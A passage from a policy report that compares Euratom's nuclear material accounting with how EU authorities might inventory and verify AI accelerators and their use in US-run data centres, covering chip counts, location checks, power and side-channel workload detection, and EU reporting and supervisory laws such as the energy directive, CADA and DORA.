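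European operators track these conditions by giving any material subject to an agreement with a foreign supplier an obligation code in the accounts. Unless the agreement forbids it, an operator may mix this material with other material, and then assigns the codes in proportion to the amounts mixed. If a factory mixes 6,000 kg of uranium under American conditions with 4,000 kg under none, 60% of everything that comes out, including the waste, carries the American code, so a 5,000 kg shipment from that mixture would count as 3,000 kg of American-coded uranium and 2,000 kg of uncoded uranium.

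Operators can even swap codes without moving any material. If a Swedish plant has 1,000 kg of uranium with the American code and a French plant has 1,000 kg of the same kind without it, the operators can ask the Commission to approve an exchange. After the exchange, the American conditions apply to the uranium in France. The two quantities have to match in properties such as enrichment and chemical and physical form.

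No instrument could identify the American share of the uranium in these examples, because the obligation exists only in the books. The account can still be reliable, because the amounts under all the codes at a plant, plus any uncoded material, have to add up to a total that inspectors can measure. An operator could give some uranium the wrong code, but it couldn't record uranium it didn't have to fulfil its obligations, or use a code to hide a loss, without creating a gap in the material balance.

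American conditions can also stop a transfer. If uranium needs a foreign government's consent to leave the EU, the operator can't send it until the Commission confirms that the government has consented. The United States therefore has a say in what happens to material on European territory, but it acts through Euratom's account.

If either side ended the agreement, its rules on safeguards, peaceful use and transfers to other countries would still apply to material already supplied. Before either side can demand the return of material, the two must consult and allow time for corrective measures. A government that takes material back must pay its fair market value.

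This required a negotiated agreement, which both governments had a reason to want. The United States needs Euratom's figures to be right because they are its evidence that Europeans are keeping to American conditions. Washington therefore has little reason to tell an American company to withhold its uranium accounts from Euratom. It might have more reason to tell American cloud companies to withhold an account of what they do for their customers.

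### What the system depends on

Euratom's legal powers would achieve much less if uranium were harder to account for. Uranium can be measured, and it doesn't disappear. If a factory received a kilogram last year, that kilogram should now be in the factory, in a recorded shipment or in the waste, and any shortfall must be explained. Reactors complicate this a little because they use up uranium and create plutonium. Operators calculate both changes and report them, at the latest when the used fuel leaves the reactor's balance area.

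The location of the material is just as important. A factory in Sweden can't make fuel out of uranium that is in Pennsylvania. The material, the work done on it and the people who measure it are all in the same place, and a European inspector can go there. So a rule based only on territory loses little information by leaving out the owner.

Local record-keeping makes the account cheaper and quicker to check, but Euratom could probably do without it more easily than the other conditions. If the records were lost, inspectors could measure the stock and start again from the new figure. If they had complete records but no access to the uranium, they would know only what the company had chosen to write down.

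The system works less well for anything that leaves no stock behind. Fuel records can show roughly how much energy a reactor has produced, because the fuel changes as it burns, but not who used the electricity. The US-Euratom agreement doesn't require tracking electricity to its users, and an agreed minute counts power that a military base draws from any network as a peaceful use.

Euratom therefore keeps mainly an inventory, and it learns how nuclear material is used from changes in the material. Accelerators would fit this kind of inventory fairly well, but their work is more like the electricity a plant generates, because the chips look the same after a training run as before it.

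## What could inspectors establish at a US-run data centre without help from its head office?

Suppose European inspectors have a legal right to enter an American company's data centre in Dublin. The local staff let them in and answer what they can, but the US head office sends nothing. The inspectors can still examine the chips and their serial numbers, the delivery and disposal papers, the electricity supply and the network links. From these they could compile a good inventory of the accelerators. They would learn much less about how the accelerators had been used, and almost nothing about who the work was for.

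### Counting the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such an inspection could work for US export controls. Before the visit, the company supplies a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery logs. Inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list. The paper rates this method as established and highly effective, but intrusive. It works best if inspectors already know which chips should be there. In Dublin the local staff could probably supply a list, because technicians who replace failed parts need to know which machine is in which rack.

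A serial-number label is not enough to show that a server is genuine. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet and test whether the equipment works.

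In a stronger check, a running chip can prove its identity using a secret key stored inside it. Somebody has to send the chip a request, though, and local staff may not have permission to do that. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for enforcing limits on where chips may operate, notes that Nvidia's remote service for such checks confirms a chip's firmware and security settings but not its location. Inspectors who relied on that service would also need cooperation from Nvidia, a second American company.

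Delivery papers help establish what should be in the building. An invoice, an air waybill and a warehouse receipt come from different companies, so a false entry in one may conflict with the others. But people can forge papers, and chips often pass through distributors and small resellers before they reach a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as having low effectiveness when used alone. Disposal papers are probably even weaker evidence, since a scrap certificate doesn't prove that anyone destroyed the chips.

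From the papers and a count of the accelerators, inspectors can draw up a balance like the one Euratom uses for uranium. If the last inspection found 60,000 accelerators in Dublin, the balance would start from that number.

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 60,000 |
| Received | + 12,000 |
| Removed | − 2,000 |
| On the books | 70,000 |
| Found | 69,400 |
| Missing | 600 |

Chips are counted, not weighed, so imprecise scales can't explain the gap. It may still have an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate the Dublin site would replace about 315 chips a year, and if technicians sent failed chips back without recording them, the gap would reach 600 in just under two years. The chips could also be in unopened boxes or at another of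 the company's sites, or somebody could have sold them.

The 600 missing chips could train a large model only slowly. If each can do 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, together they perform 2.4×10^17 FLOP per second and would need about 16 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. But if 20 data centres each lost 600 chips to the same buyer, the buyer would have 12,000 and could reach 10^25 FLOP in 24 days. A European body would therefore have to add up the gaps across sites and companies, because a loss that looks tolerable at one site might be part of a much larger one.

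Inspectors can find out that chips are missing without scanning every one. If they pick 350 serial numbers at random from the company's records and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 600 that are missing. They should also pick machines on the floor and look for them in the records, since only this second check can reveal chips that the company never declared.

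Neither check helps if the undeclared chips are in another building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had looked only for large sites. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 600 chips would need less than 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of compute that matters shrinks.

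An inventory would be enough to check compliance with some rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a cap on how much compute a company may own can be checked without knowing how the compute is used. Inspectors in Dublin could do a lot to help enforce such a cap, even if the head office never replied.

### Checking locations between visits

An inspection shows where the chips were on one day. Between visits, a trusted server at a known place could send a message to each chip and time the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond of sending the message, the chip can't be more than 150 km from the server. The real limit is tighter, because signals travel more slowly in fibre and the chip takes time to respond. The chip signs its reply with its secret key so that another machine can't answer for it.

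An operator can make a chip seem further away than it is by delaying its replies. A fast private line can make the chip seem nearer than it is if the distance estimate assumes ordinary internet routes. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can make a different chip answer in its place, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats as the main security issue. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't reply at all.

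Avellar and Grunewald say a government could introduce this method in about a year. They put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates the software version as feasible in the near term, but finds that a strongly tamper-resistant version still needs research. A separate device beside each chip might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

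Nvidia's version of the location check is optional for customers and measures the delay between a chip and servers that Nvidia runs. A European body could set up its own servers, but the chips would respond to them only if Nvidia's firmware and the operator's network allowed it. Nvidia's technology also wouldn't cover the chips that Google designs for itself. Location checks might save inspectors some trips, but the EU would still rely on American companies.

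### Power, cables and the limits of physical evidence

If each accelerator needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 70,000 declared would draw about 100 MW. The grid company has its own meter, so inspectors can check the site's consumption without trusting the operator. A steady draw of 130 MW would suggest undeclared machines, and a draw of 40 MW would suggest that many of the declared ones were off or idle. Inspectors would need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators before relying on the meter reading.

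Network links are harder to interpret. Inspectors can trace the cables leaving the building and measure how much data they carry. A large training run within one site may exchange little data with the outside world, whereas a chatbot service has to receive questions and send answers all day. Heavy traffic to another data centre could mean that the two sites are working on one job, or it could be a routine backup. Encryption would usually stop inspectors from telling which.

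The inspectors could now calculate the site's computing capacity. At 40% utilisation, 70,000 chips perform 2.8×10^19 FLOP per second, or about 7×10^25 FLOP in 30 days, which is enough for a training run several times larger than 10^25 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2×10^11 FLOP to produce each token, which is a word or part of one, so in principle the same compute could instead produce 350 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. The chip count would be the same in both cases and the month's electricity bill might be too, and neither would identify the customer.

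Inspectors could not recount the FLOP a job used by making a second visit. When a job ends, the provider clears the memory and gives the machines to the next customer, so evidence of past use has to come from records made at the time or from instruments that were already running.

### Usage records and the control plane

The idea of using cloud companies as record-keepers for AI regulation comes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argued that providers could secure AI systems, keep records of compute use, verify what customers reported and cut off those who broke the rules. They considered record-keeping highly feasible because providers already collect most of the data this requires, in order to bill customers and maintain their machines. The table summarises their findings on the main types of record.

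| Record | Do providers collect it? | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names and payment data | Yes | Who rented the machines, if the details are true |
| Billing data, such as machine types and hours | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Readings from a cluster, such as power and internal traffic | Yes | The probable type and size of a job |
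| Readings from single machines, such as how busy each chip was | Some do | A closer estimate of the type and size |
| The customer's code, data and settings | No | What the job actually was |

Billing data would be especially useful to inspectors because customers can hardly alter them. But providers deliberately avoid collecting the records that would prove what a job was, so even with full cooperation from the head office, inspectors could usually only estimate the type of work.

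Without the head office's help, inspectors would first have to find the records. When a customer in Paris asks for 1,000 accelerators in Dublin, the request goes to the provider's control plane, the software that allocates, monitors and switches off machines. It checks the customer's account, starts free machines, measures how long they run and sends the hours to a billing system. The software that records which customer is using the Dublin machines may run in another building or another country.

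Providers can divide these tasks in many ways. The software that starts machines may run close to them, so that a broken cable doesn't stop the service, while contracts and bills are kept in a central system. Logs might stay in Dublin for a few days before the provider copies them elsewhere and deletes the originals. *Governing Through the Cloud* found that no major provider had published exactly how it allocates machines, measures use and bills for it. Inspectors therefore couldn't tell in advance whether the records they wanted were in the building.

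Inspectors might learn little from the disks in the building, even if those disks hold the relevant data. Providers commonly encrypt stored data and spread them over many machines, and staff elsewhere may control the keys. An inspector who removed a disk could end up with unreadable fragments of several companies' files.

A site manager who says she can't produce a list of customers may well be telling the truth. Data centre technicians need access to racks, cooling equipment and fault reports, but they can replace a failed accelerator without knowing who was using it. Providers use software to restrict access to customer information, to protect customers from dishonest employees and from intruders who steal an employee's password. An order to the local staff can't remove those restrictions.

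Interviews with local staff would still have some value. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the employees likely to know about different kinds of violation. Construction and maintenance workers would know about undeclared hardware, so they could help inspectors check the inventory. For an undeclared job on declared machines, the likely witnesses include the AI engineers who ran it, the managers who ordered it and the staff who oversee the cluster. Many of these people may work outside Dublin, so interviews with local staff could miss them.

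Jobs that use more than one region add to the difficulty. Two data centres can train a model together by working on different batches of data and regularly combining their results, or engineers can train the model in one place for two weeks, save its weights, and continue in another. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A single link of 100 gigabits per second, a typical speed at the edge of a data centre, could carry the weights from Dublin to Virginia in under three minutes. Inspectors in Dublin might have excellent evidence of the first two weeks without knowing that the run had continued. A customer could also divide a run among several providers or accounts, so even one company's complete records would show only part of it.

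### Measuring the work from outside

If inspectors cannot get the records, they could try to observe the machines while they work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six independent ways of checking AI activity: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network data, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence work. The three that depend on people could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. It would probably be possible to evade the three technical ones until researchers had made substantial progress. Several 2026 studies have tested parts of the technical approach.

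The least intrusive tool is a meter on the whole site's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, and repeat this about once a second, so power use rises and falls with the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that follows a rhythm even when its speed drifts. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two readings a second.

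The method also worked fairly well against attempts to hide training. By greatly varying the amount of work between pauses, an operator could avoid detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method detected at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small experiments, this tactic also required 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

However, all the power data came from a simulation. The meter detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other software with a similar cycle would also trigger it. In the simulated data centre, one main job accounted for nine tenths of the peak power. A cloud site with hundreds of customers might produce a much noisier signal.

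Measuring the amount of computation is harder than detecting training. The power a site draws is roughly P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power for cooling and everything else. A meter measures only P. Suppose 60 MW goes into computation. If each operation takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the site performs 3×10^19 operations per second. At 1 picojoule it performs twice as many, and the meter reading is the same. The operator can change r by using a different number format, voltage or arrangement of data.

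In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much work an operator could hide in this way on Nvidia A100 chips, as a share of the most the machines could do in the number format the operator had declared. The upper limit was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster format, and an A100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit integers as with the 16-bit numbers common in training. An actual schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41. The upper limit fell to 0.059 when the inspectors had several extra advantages, such as the ability to rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions.

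Even 0.059 of peak capacity is a lot of computation at a large site. The 70,000 chips in Dublin have a peak capacity of about 1.8×10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so if the A100 result applied to them, the operator could hide about 10^25 FLOP a month, enough for a large training run. A share of 0.41 would be about 7×10^25 FLOP, as much as the whole site does in a month at 40% utilisation. A power meter is therefore a poor way to measure the amount of computation, though it can help inspectors recognise the type of work.

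Sensors on individual chips give more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the electric current of an Nvidia H200 in five-second samples while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software told training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were new to it. Some ways of disguising training reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%.

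Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU during permitted work and looked for anything different, rather than teaching software to recognise forbidden work. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

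These results depend on an honest recording at the start. Kimpson found that if the half-hour recording used to set the alarm threshold included about 90 seconds of training, the method could miss training that shared the chip with permitted work. Inspectors would get no warning of the failure. The experiment also used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. To cover Dublin in the same detail, inspectors would need 70,000 probes. They could instead put one on each rack, with a larger margin of error.

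A public cloud poses a further problem for this method, because someone must first declare what work is permitted. A company that uses its own data centre for one service might be able to do that, but a cloud provider's customers start and stop thousands of different programs, and the provider often doesn't know what they are. Inspectors would also need somebody to run the permitted work while they recorded it, and the provider controls access to the machines.

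The chips already produce some useful readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine standard measurements from Nvidia GPUs, including temperature, power and memory use. Software can read them once a second without slowing the job or seeing the customer's code. Kimpson cites 98% accuracy for a classifier of this kind, although it detected only 43% of training that was disguised in one particular way. Using these readings would be much cheaper than adding probes, but they pass through hardware and software that the operator controls, so inspectors who didn't trust the operator would have little reason to trust the readings.

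Network taps could provide direct evidence of the work, since they copy the data entering and leaving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could later rerun the declared work on separate, trusted machines and check whether the inputs and outputs matched the fingerprints. A device would have to cover every outside link, and someone would have to check separately that there were no secret connections. Rerunning the work also requires the customer's model and data. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips to install the most thorough taps.

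Security features inside the chips might eventually let inspectors bypass the head office. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a customer could send this certificate straight to a regulator without revealing anything else. Limited versions of these features exist, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doubts that the current and next generations of chips are secure enough, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading manufacturers. Correcting the flaws might require replacing millions of chips. A customer with something to hide would also have no reason to volunteer a certificate, so the chips would have to produce one for every job.

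The closest equivalent to a material balance for use is what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls compute accounting. Inspectors measure the total number of hours for which chips were active, then subtract the hours that the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

If all 70,000 chips in Dublin run for 30 days, they provide 50.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the company declares a training run of 3×10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for about 21 million chip-hours, and other declared work has to account for the remaining 29 million. But if the company achieved 50% utilisation, the run would have taken less than 17 million chip-hours. The company could have used the extra 4 million for another 7.5×10^24 FLOP without leaving a gap in the account.

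Inspectors could prevent this by assuming the highest utilisation anyone could plausibly achieve, but an honest company with less efficient software would then seem to have millions of unexplained chip-hours. The assumed figure matters a great deal because utilisation varies from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

Inspectors could measure chip-hours in Dublin with electricity meters on the servers, but not the declared number of operations. The customer or the head office would have to supply that figure, along with the code and data needed to check it.

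## What can EU authorities require US cloud providers to disclose?

The figures that inspectors couldn't measure in Dublin would have to come from the provider or its customers, so an EU account of AI compute needs a law that obliges them to report. American cloud companies already have to tell European authorities about the electricity their data centres use, the legal entities through which they operate, their dealings with banks, and the compute that went into some AI models. But no EU law requires regular reports on how many accelerators a site holds or who used them.

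Having an American parent rarely excuses a company from reporting, but it matters more when a European official wants to check the report by consulting records or people in the United States.

### Energy reports

The broadest reporting duty comes from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, which requires data centres to disclose their energy and water use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The duty applies to data centres whose installed IT equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. About 400 H100s and their servers would need that much power, so the rules should cover nearly every site that matters for AI. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

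The data centre's operator must report, whatever its nationality, as with Euratom. A colocation company reports on its building, including its customers' machines. A cloud provider reports on the buildings it manages itself. Operators send the previous calendar year's figures to a European database by 15 May each year, directly or through a national scheme. They file separately for each data centre, even if several share a campus.

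At Sines, Start Campus would presumably report as a colocation operator. Nscale, which owns the accelerators, would be its customer, and Microsoft would be a customer of Nscale. Start Campus would have to name the data centre's owner and operator on the form, but need not name Nscale or Microsoft. It may also collect figures from its customers through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism", so the database can include a tenant's machines without the tenant's name.

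The table groups the indicators by what they could tell an official about AI hardware.

| Indicators | What the operator reports | What they reveal about accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Power and energy | Installed IT power; yearly consumption of the site and of its IT equipment | The most accelerators the site could hold |
| Floor area | Area of the site and of its computer rooms | Whether the racks use unusually much power, when combined with the power figures |
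| Server capacity | Combined score on a standard server benchmark | Very little |
| Storage | Capacity in petabytes | Nothing |
| Data traffic | Bandwidth and yearly traffic in each direction | A weak hint of whether the site trains models or serves users |
| Cooling, water, heat and renewable energy | Temperatures, volumes and energy sources | Almost nothing |

The server capacity indicator can fail to reflect AI accelerators. It is the sum of the servers' scores on SERT, a server efficiency benchmark, and operators can take a score from a table of central processor (CPU) part numbers. A server with two CPUs and eight H100 accelerators could therefore get the same score as one with the same CPUs and no accelerators. Operators also don't have to include servers installed before the regulation came into force in June 2024.

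An official could learn more from power and floor area. For example, a site might report 80 megawatts (MW) of installed IT power, 2,000 square metres of computer rooms and 490,000 megawatt-hours of IT consumption in a year. If each rack and the space around it take up 3 square metres, the site has about 670 racks, averaging 120 kW each. That average is within Saari and Wu's range for AI data centres and about eight times the top of their range for traditional ones, so the site is probably full of accelerators. If each accelerator uses 1.25 kW, including its share of the server, the site could have up to 64,000 of them. Equipment running at full power all year would have used about 700,000 megawatt-hours, so the average load was 70%.

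This estimate is useful to a planning ministry but not reliable enough for an inventory. If the chips were a newer type that drew twice as much power, there would be only half as many. If a site mixed AI racks with ordinary servers, its average would match neither. The energy figure also covers a whole year, so it can't show whether the machines ran one training job in March or a chatbot throughout.

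### Who sees the reports, and how many arrive

The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual data centres confidential. The public gets national and EU totals for measures such as installed power and energy use, and averages by size or type of data centre if the group includes at least three sites. The published figures don't break down the totals by the operator's nationality.

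An EU compute office inside the Commission might be able to use the individual reports, since one stated purpose of the database is to support planning and decisions by the Commission and member states. Researchers and foreign governments could not use them and would have to trust the Commission's totals. Even a complete database would therefore fail the test that somebody other than the declarant can check the account. A treaty partner would be in a worse position, because it would be trusting the EU to have checked the companies.

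Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope helped to write the confidentiality rule. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces it to comments they sent the Commission at the start of 2024. The first draft, from December 2023, provided for publication "in aggregated form". Microsoft and DigitalEurope each proposed the same new article, which made all figures about individual sites confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The final text of March 2024 contained the article almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* prints the two versions side by side.

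An EU official told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal and that the text the Commission adopted reflected the comments it received. Microsoft said it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. Ten legal scholars thought the confidentiality clause could break EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to remove the clause.

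People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the figures are kept secret because operators might stop reporting if they were published. Even with secrecy, only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had filed a report, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. Perhaps even fewer would have reported without the secrecy clause, but it wasn't enough to secure compliance.

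Those figures imply about 2,140 eligible data centres, of which about 1,370 sent no data. If the unreliable data were spread evenly, the Commission would have good figures for about 29% of eligible sites. Those sites' share of computing capacity could be much higher, because a hyperscaler with a large legal department is more likely to file than a small firm with one building. It could also be lower, if the missing sites are large. It isn't possible to tell from the published totals which is true, or whether American operators comply better or worse than European ones.

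This failure comes from a lack of enforcement, not from companies having their headquarters abroad. The missing data centres are in the EU and have grid connections and building permits, so national authorities can find and penalise them. The regulation also has no inspection system of its own, but operators must keep a record of their measuring devices and measurement points for ten years, which would help anyone checking the readings later.

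### A public label for each data centre

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published a second regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It would give individual data centres a sustainability label like the ones on refrigerators. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to scrutinise it before it can enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

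The labels will have grades from A to G for two ratios. Power usage effectiveness is the site's total energy consumption divided by that of its IT equipment. Water usage effectiveness is the water the site takes in per kilowatt-hour of IT consumption. Both measure how efficiently the building supports its IT equipment, so a data centre full of accelerators could get the same grades as one full of email servers.

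Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a law firm's summary of the July 2026 draft, gives 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. The labels would be public, which requires amending the confidentiality clause. They would benefit people who live near a data centre but add almost nothing to an account of compute.

One of the less prominent but more important changes in the July draft requires operators to measure IT consumption at each rack. They would still report only the total, but the readings would show which racks drew 120 kW and which drew 12, and therefore where the accelerators probably were. An inspector entitled to see the readings could use them to choose which racks to open.

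The European Commission's draft of March 2026 removed the data traffic indicators. They weren't needed for the label, and parts of the industry had found them difficult to report. They were never strong evidence, but they were the only figures in the database that might have helped distinguish a site used to train AI models from one used to answer users' questions.

Industry has objected mostly to the ratings. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, states its main complaint in its title. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) called performance standards premature and asked for a phased approach. Neither complaint justifies leaving out a count of accelerators, since that count doesn't depend on the climate or the cooling system.

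The EU will have opportunities to add a reporting line for the number and type of accelerators. The Commission has to review the July draft's scheme by the end of 2028, and Linklaters notes that the review may consider indicators for IT equipment and partial auditing of the reported data. The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centres. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a public consultation runs until 14 December 2026 and a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027. A cloud provider could easily report its accelerators, because it can't rent out machines without knowing which ones it has, but a colocation company would have to ask its customers.

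### What CADA would add

Article 15 of CADA would have the Commission monitor the EU's compute capacity but would not require operators to send it any information. The Commission would have to rely on the energy database, market research and whatever companies chose to tell it.

Other parts of the proposal come close to filling this gap but don't. Member states could set sustainability requirements in special zones for new data centres, using some of the energy regulation's indicators, but the European Commission's list of those indicators does not include server capacity. Companies seeking "strategic project" status would have to show that they meet the criteria, but this requirement would apply only to applicants.

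Article 29 would let the Commission ask cloud providers for "all the necessary information", but only to design the method by which governments assess the risks of their own cloud use. A provider could reasonably object to a demand for a list of every accelerator in Ireland. A provider that refused would not face the penalties in Article 24, because those apply to a different chapter.

Article 26 contains the strongest investigative powers. National authorities could require information from providers and from anyone else likely to know about an infringement. They could inspect business premises, copy or seize information in any form, and question staff. They could also impose fines, including penalties that grow until the company complies. As written, these powers are close to what a compute inspector would want.

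But authorities could use these powers only where they need them for their tasks under Article 17, which covers the recognition of cloud services that public bodies may buy. A provider applies for recognition at one of several assurance levels, and the authority checks the evidence. The authority would therefore investigate whether the service meets the criteria for its level, which would usually not require knowing how many chips the provider has or which AI developer rented them. A provider that never applied would have little reason to expect an inspection, but most large providers would probably apply, because public bodies would generally have to buy recognised services.

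Determining which authority is responsible is also difficult. Article 25 gives exclusive competence to the member state where the provider has its main establishment, meaning the head office or registered office from which it exercises its main financial functions and operational control. For an American hyperscaler, operational control may be in the United States. The obvious solution is to use the location of its European subsidiary, which would leave Ireland and Luxembourg supervising much of the market. If the subsidiary were in Ireland, a German authority with doubts about a Frankfurt data centre would have to ask the Irish authority to investigate, which would have up to two months to give its assessment.

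Euratom inspectors don't have this problem, because the Commission inspects a plant regardless of where the company has its main office. CADA follows a pattern common in EU digital law, which makes sense for judging a service offered in the same form across Europe but is less suitable for counting machines in a particular building.

None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, are concerned and consider it discriminatory. The dispute is about access to the European market, so an amendment requiring all operators, including European ones, to report their accelerators might be less controversial than the rest of the proposal.

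### Financial supervisors and their cloud suppliers

The EU already supervises American cloud companies directly for one purpose, to protect the financial system. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the computer systems that banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on. Because a week-long failure at a large cloud provider might leave hundreds of banks unable to process payments, the law allows European supervisors to examine the provider as well as the banks.

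Every financial firm has to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and give it to its supervisor. Three EU bodies, which supervise banking, insurance and financial markets, combine the registers and look for suppliers the financial system could not easily do without. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A supplier they intend to designate as critical has six weeks to respond. After the designation, one of the three bodies becomes its "lead overseer".

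In November 2025 the supervisors published their first list, with 19 companies, about half of which belong to American groups. It includes the European businesses of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud divisions, as well as Equinix and Interxion, a colocation firm owned by the American company Digital Realty. The same supervisors therefore oversee both the companies that run the cloud machines and some of those that rent space to them. An authority would need oversight of both to work out who runs what at a site with several operators.

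A critical supplier from outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation, or financial firms may no longer use it. The hyperscalers already had European subsidiaries, but the rule ensures that the supervisor has a company within reach of European courts. It resembles the Euratom rule that makes the local managers of a foreign-controlled plant responsible for every duty. But unlike the managers in Västerås, who have the uranium on site, a subsidiary in Luxembourg may not have access to its parent's usage logs.

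The lead overseer can demand any information it needs for its task, including contracts, internal policies, security audits and incident reports. It can examine records, take copies and ask the company's representatives to explain them. It can also inspect business premises, including head offices and operation centres. The overseer can order the company to produce relevant documents even if they are stored outside Europe, such as a log in Virginia.

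Physical inspection outside the EU is much harder. Article 36 allows it only if the overseer can't achieve its aims through the subsidiary or at premises in the EU. The inspection must be necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms. The company must consent, and the foreign country's authorities must not object after the overseer notifies them. Microsoft or the US government could therefore block an inspection in Redmond. The overseer would then have to work from the facts and documents available to it, and record what it couldn't establish.

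Like the inspectors in Dublin, the overseer can therefore obtain a document from the head office but can't go there to check whether it is complete. This may be tolerable for a bank supervisor, because a false report about backup systems tends to come to light when the systems fail and the bank notices. But a false report about who used 10,000 accelerators last spring might go unnoticed.

If a company refuses to provide information or submit to an investigation, the overseer can impose a daily penalty after giving it at least 30 days to comply. The penalty can reach 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover and run for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €100 billion could owe about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months, which is 0.5% of its annual turnover. If the penalty were based only on a European subsidiary with turnover of €10 billion, the total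 would be €50 million. A company that wanted to protect an important customer's secrets might be willing to pay either amount.

As a heavier sanction, national authorities can require financial firms to suspend a supplier's service or end their contracts with it, but only as a last resort when the supplier hasn't dealt with a serious risk. This needs no cooperation from the United States, but its value depends on whether customers can switch to another provider. Three American companies have about 70% of the cloud market, so ordering hundreds of banks to leave one of them could cause the kind of disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

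DORA is still the closest model for a compute supervisor. It applies to the few companies that matter most, wherever their parents are based, and charges them fees to fund the supervision. It also gives supervisors information from both sides of a contract. A bank's register should match what its cloud provider reports, just as one nuclear plant's shipments should match another's receipts.

A compute supervisor couldn't use these powers as they stand, because they exist to protect financial stability. The registers cover only financial firms' contracts, so an AI developer that rents many accelerators may not appear in any of them. They also record services and suppliers rather than machine hours. The overseer might get a list of accelerators if they mattered to a bank's service, but not for a general count.

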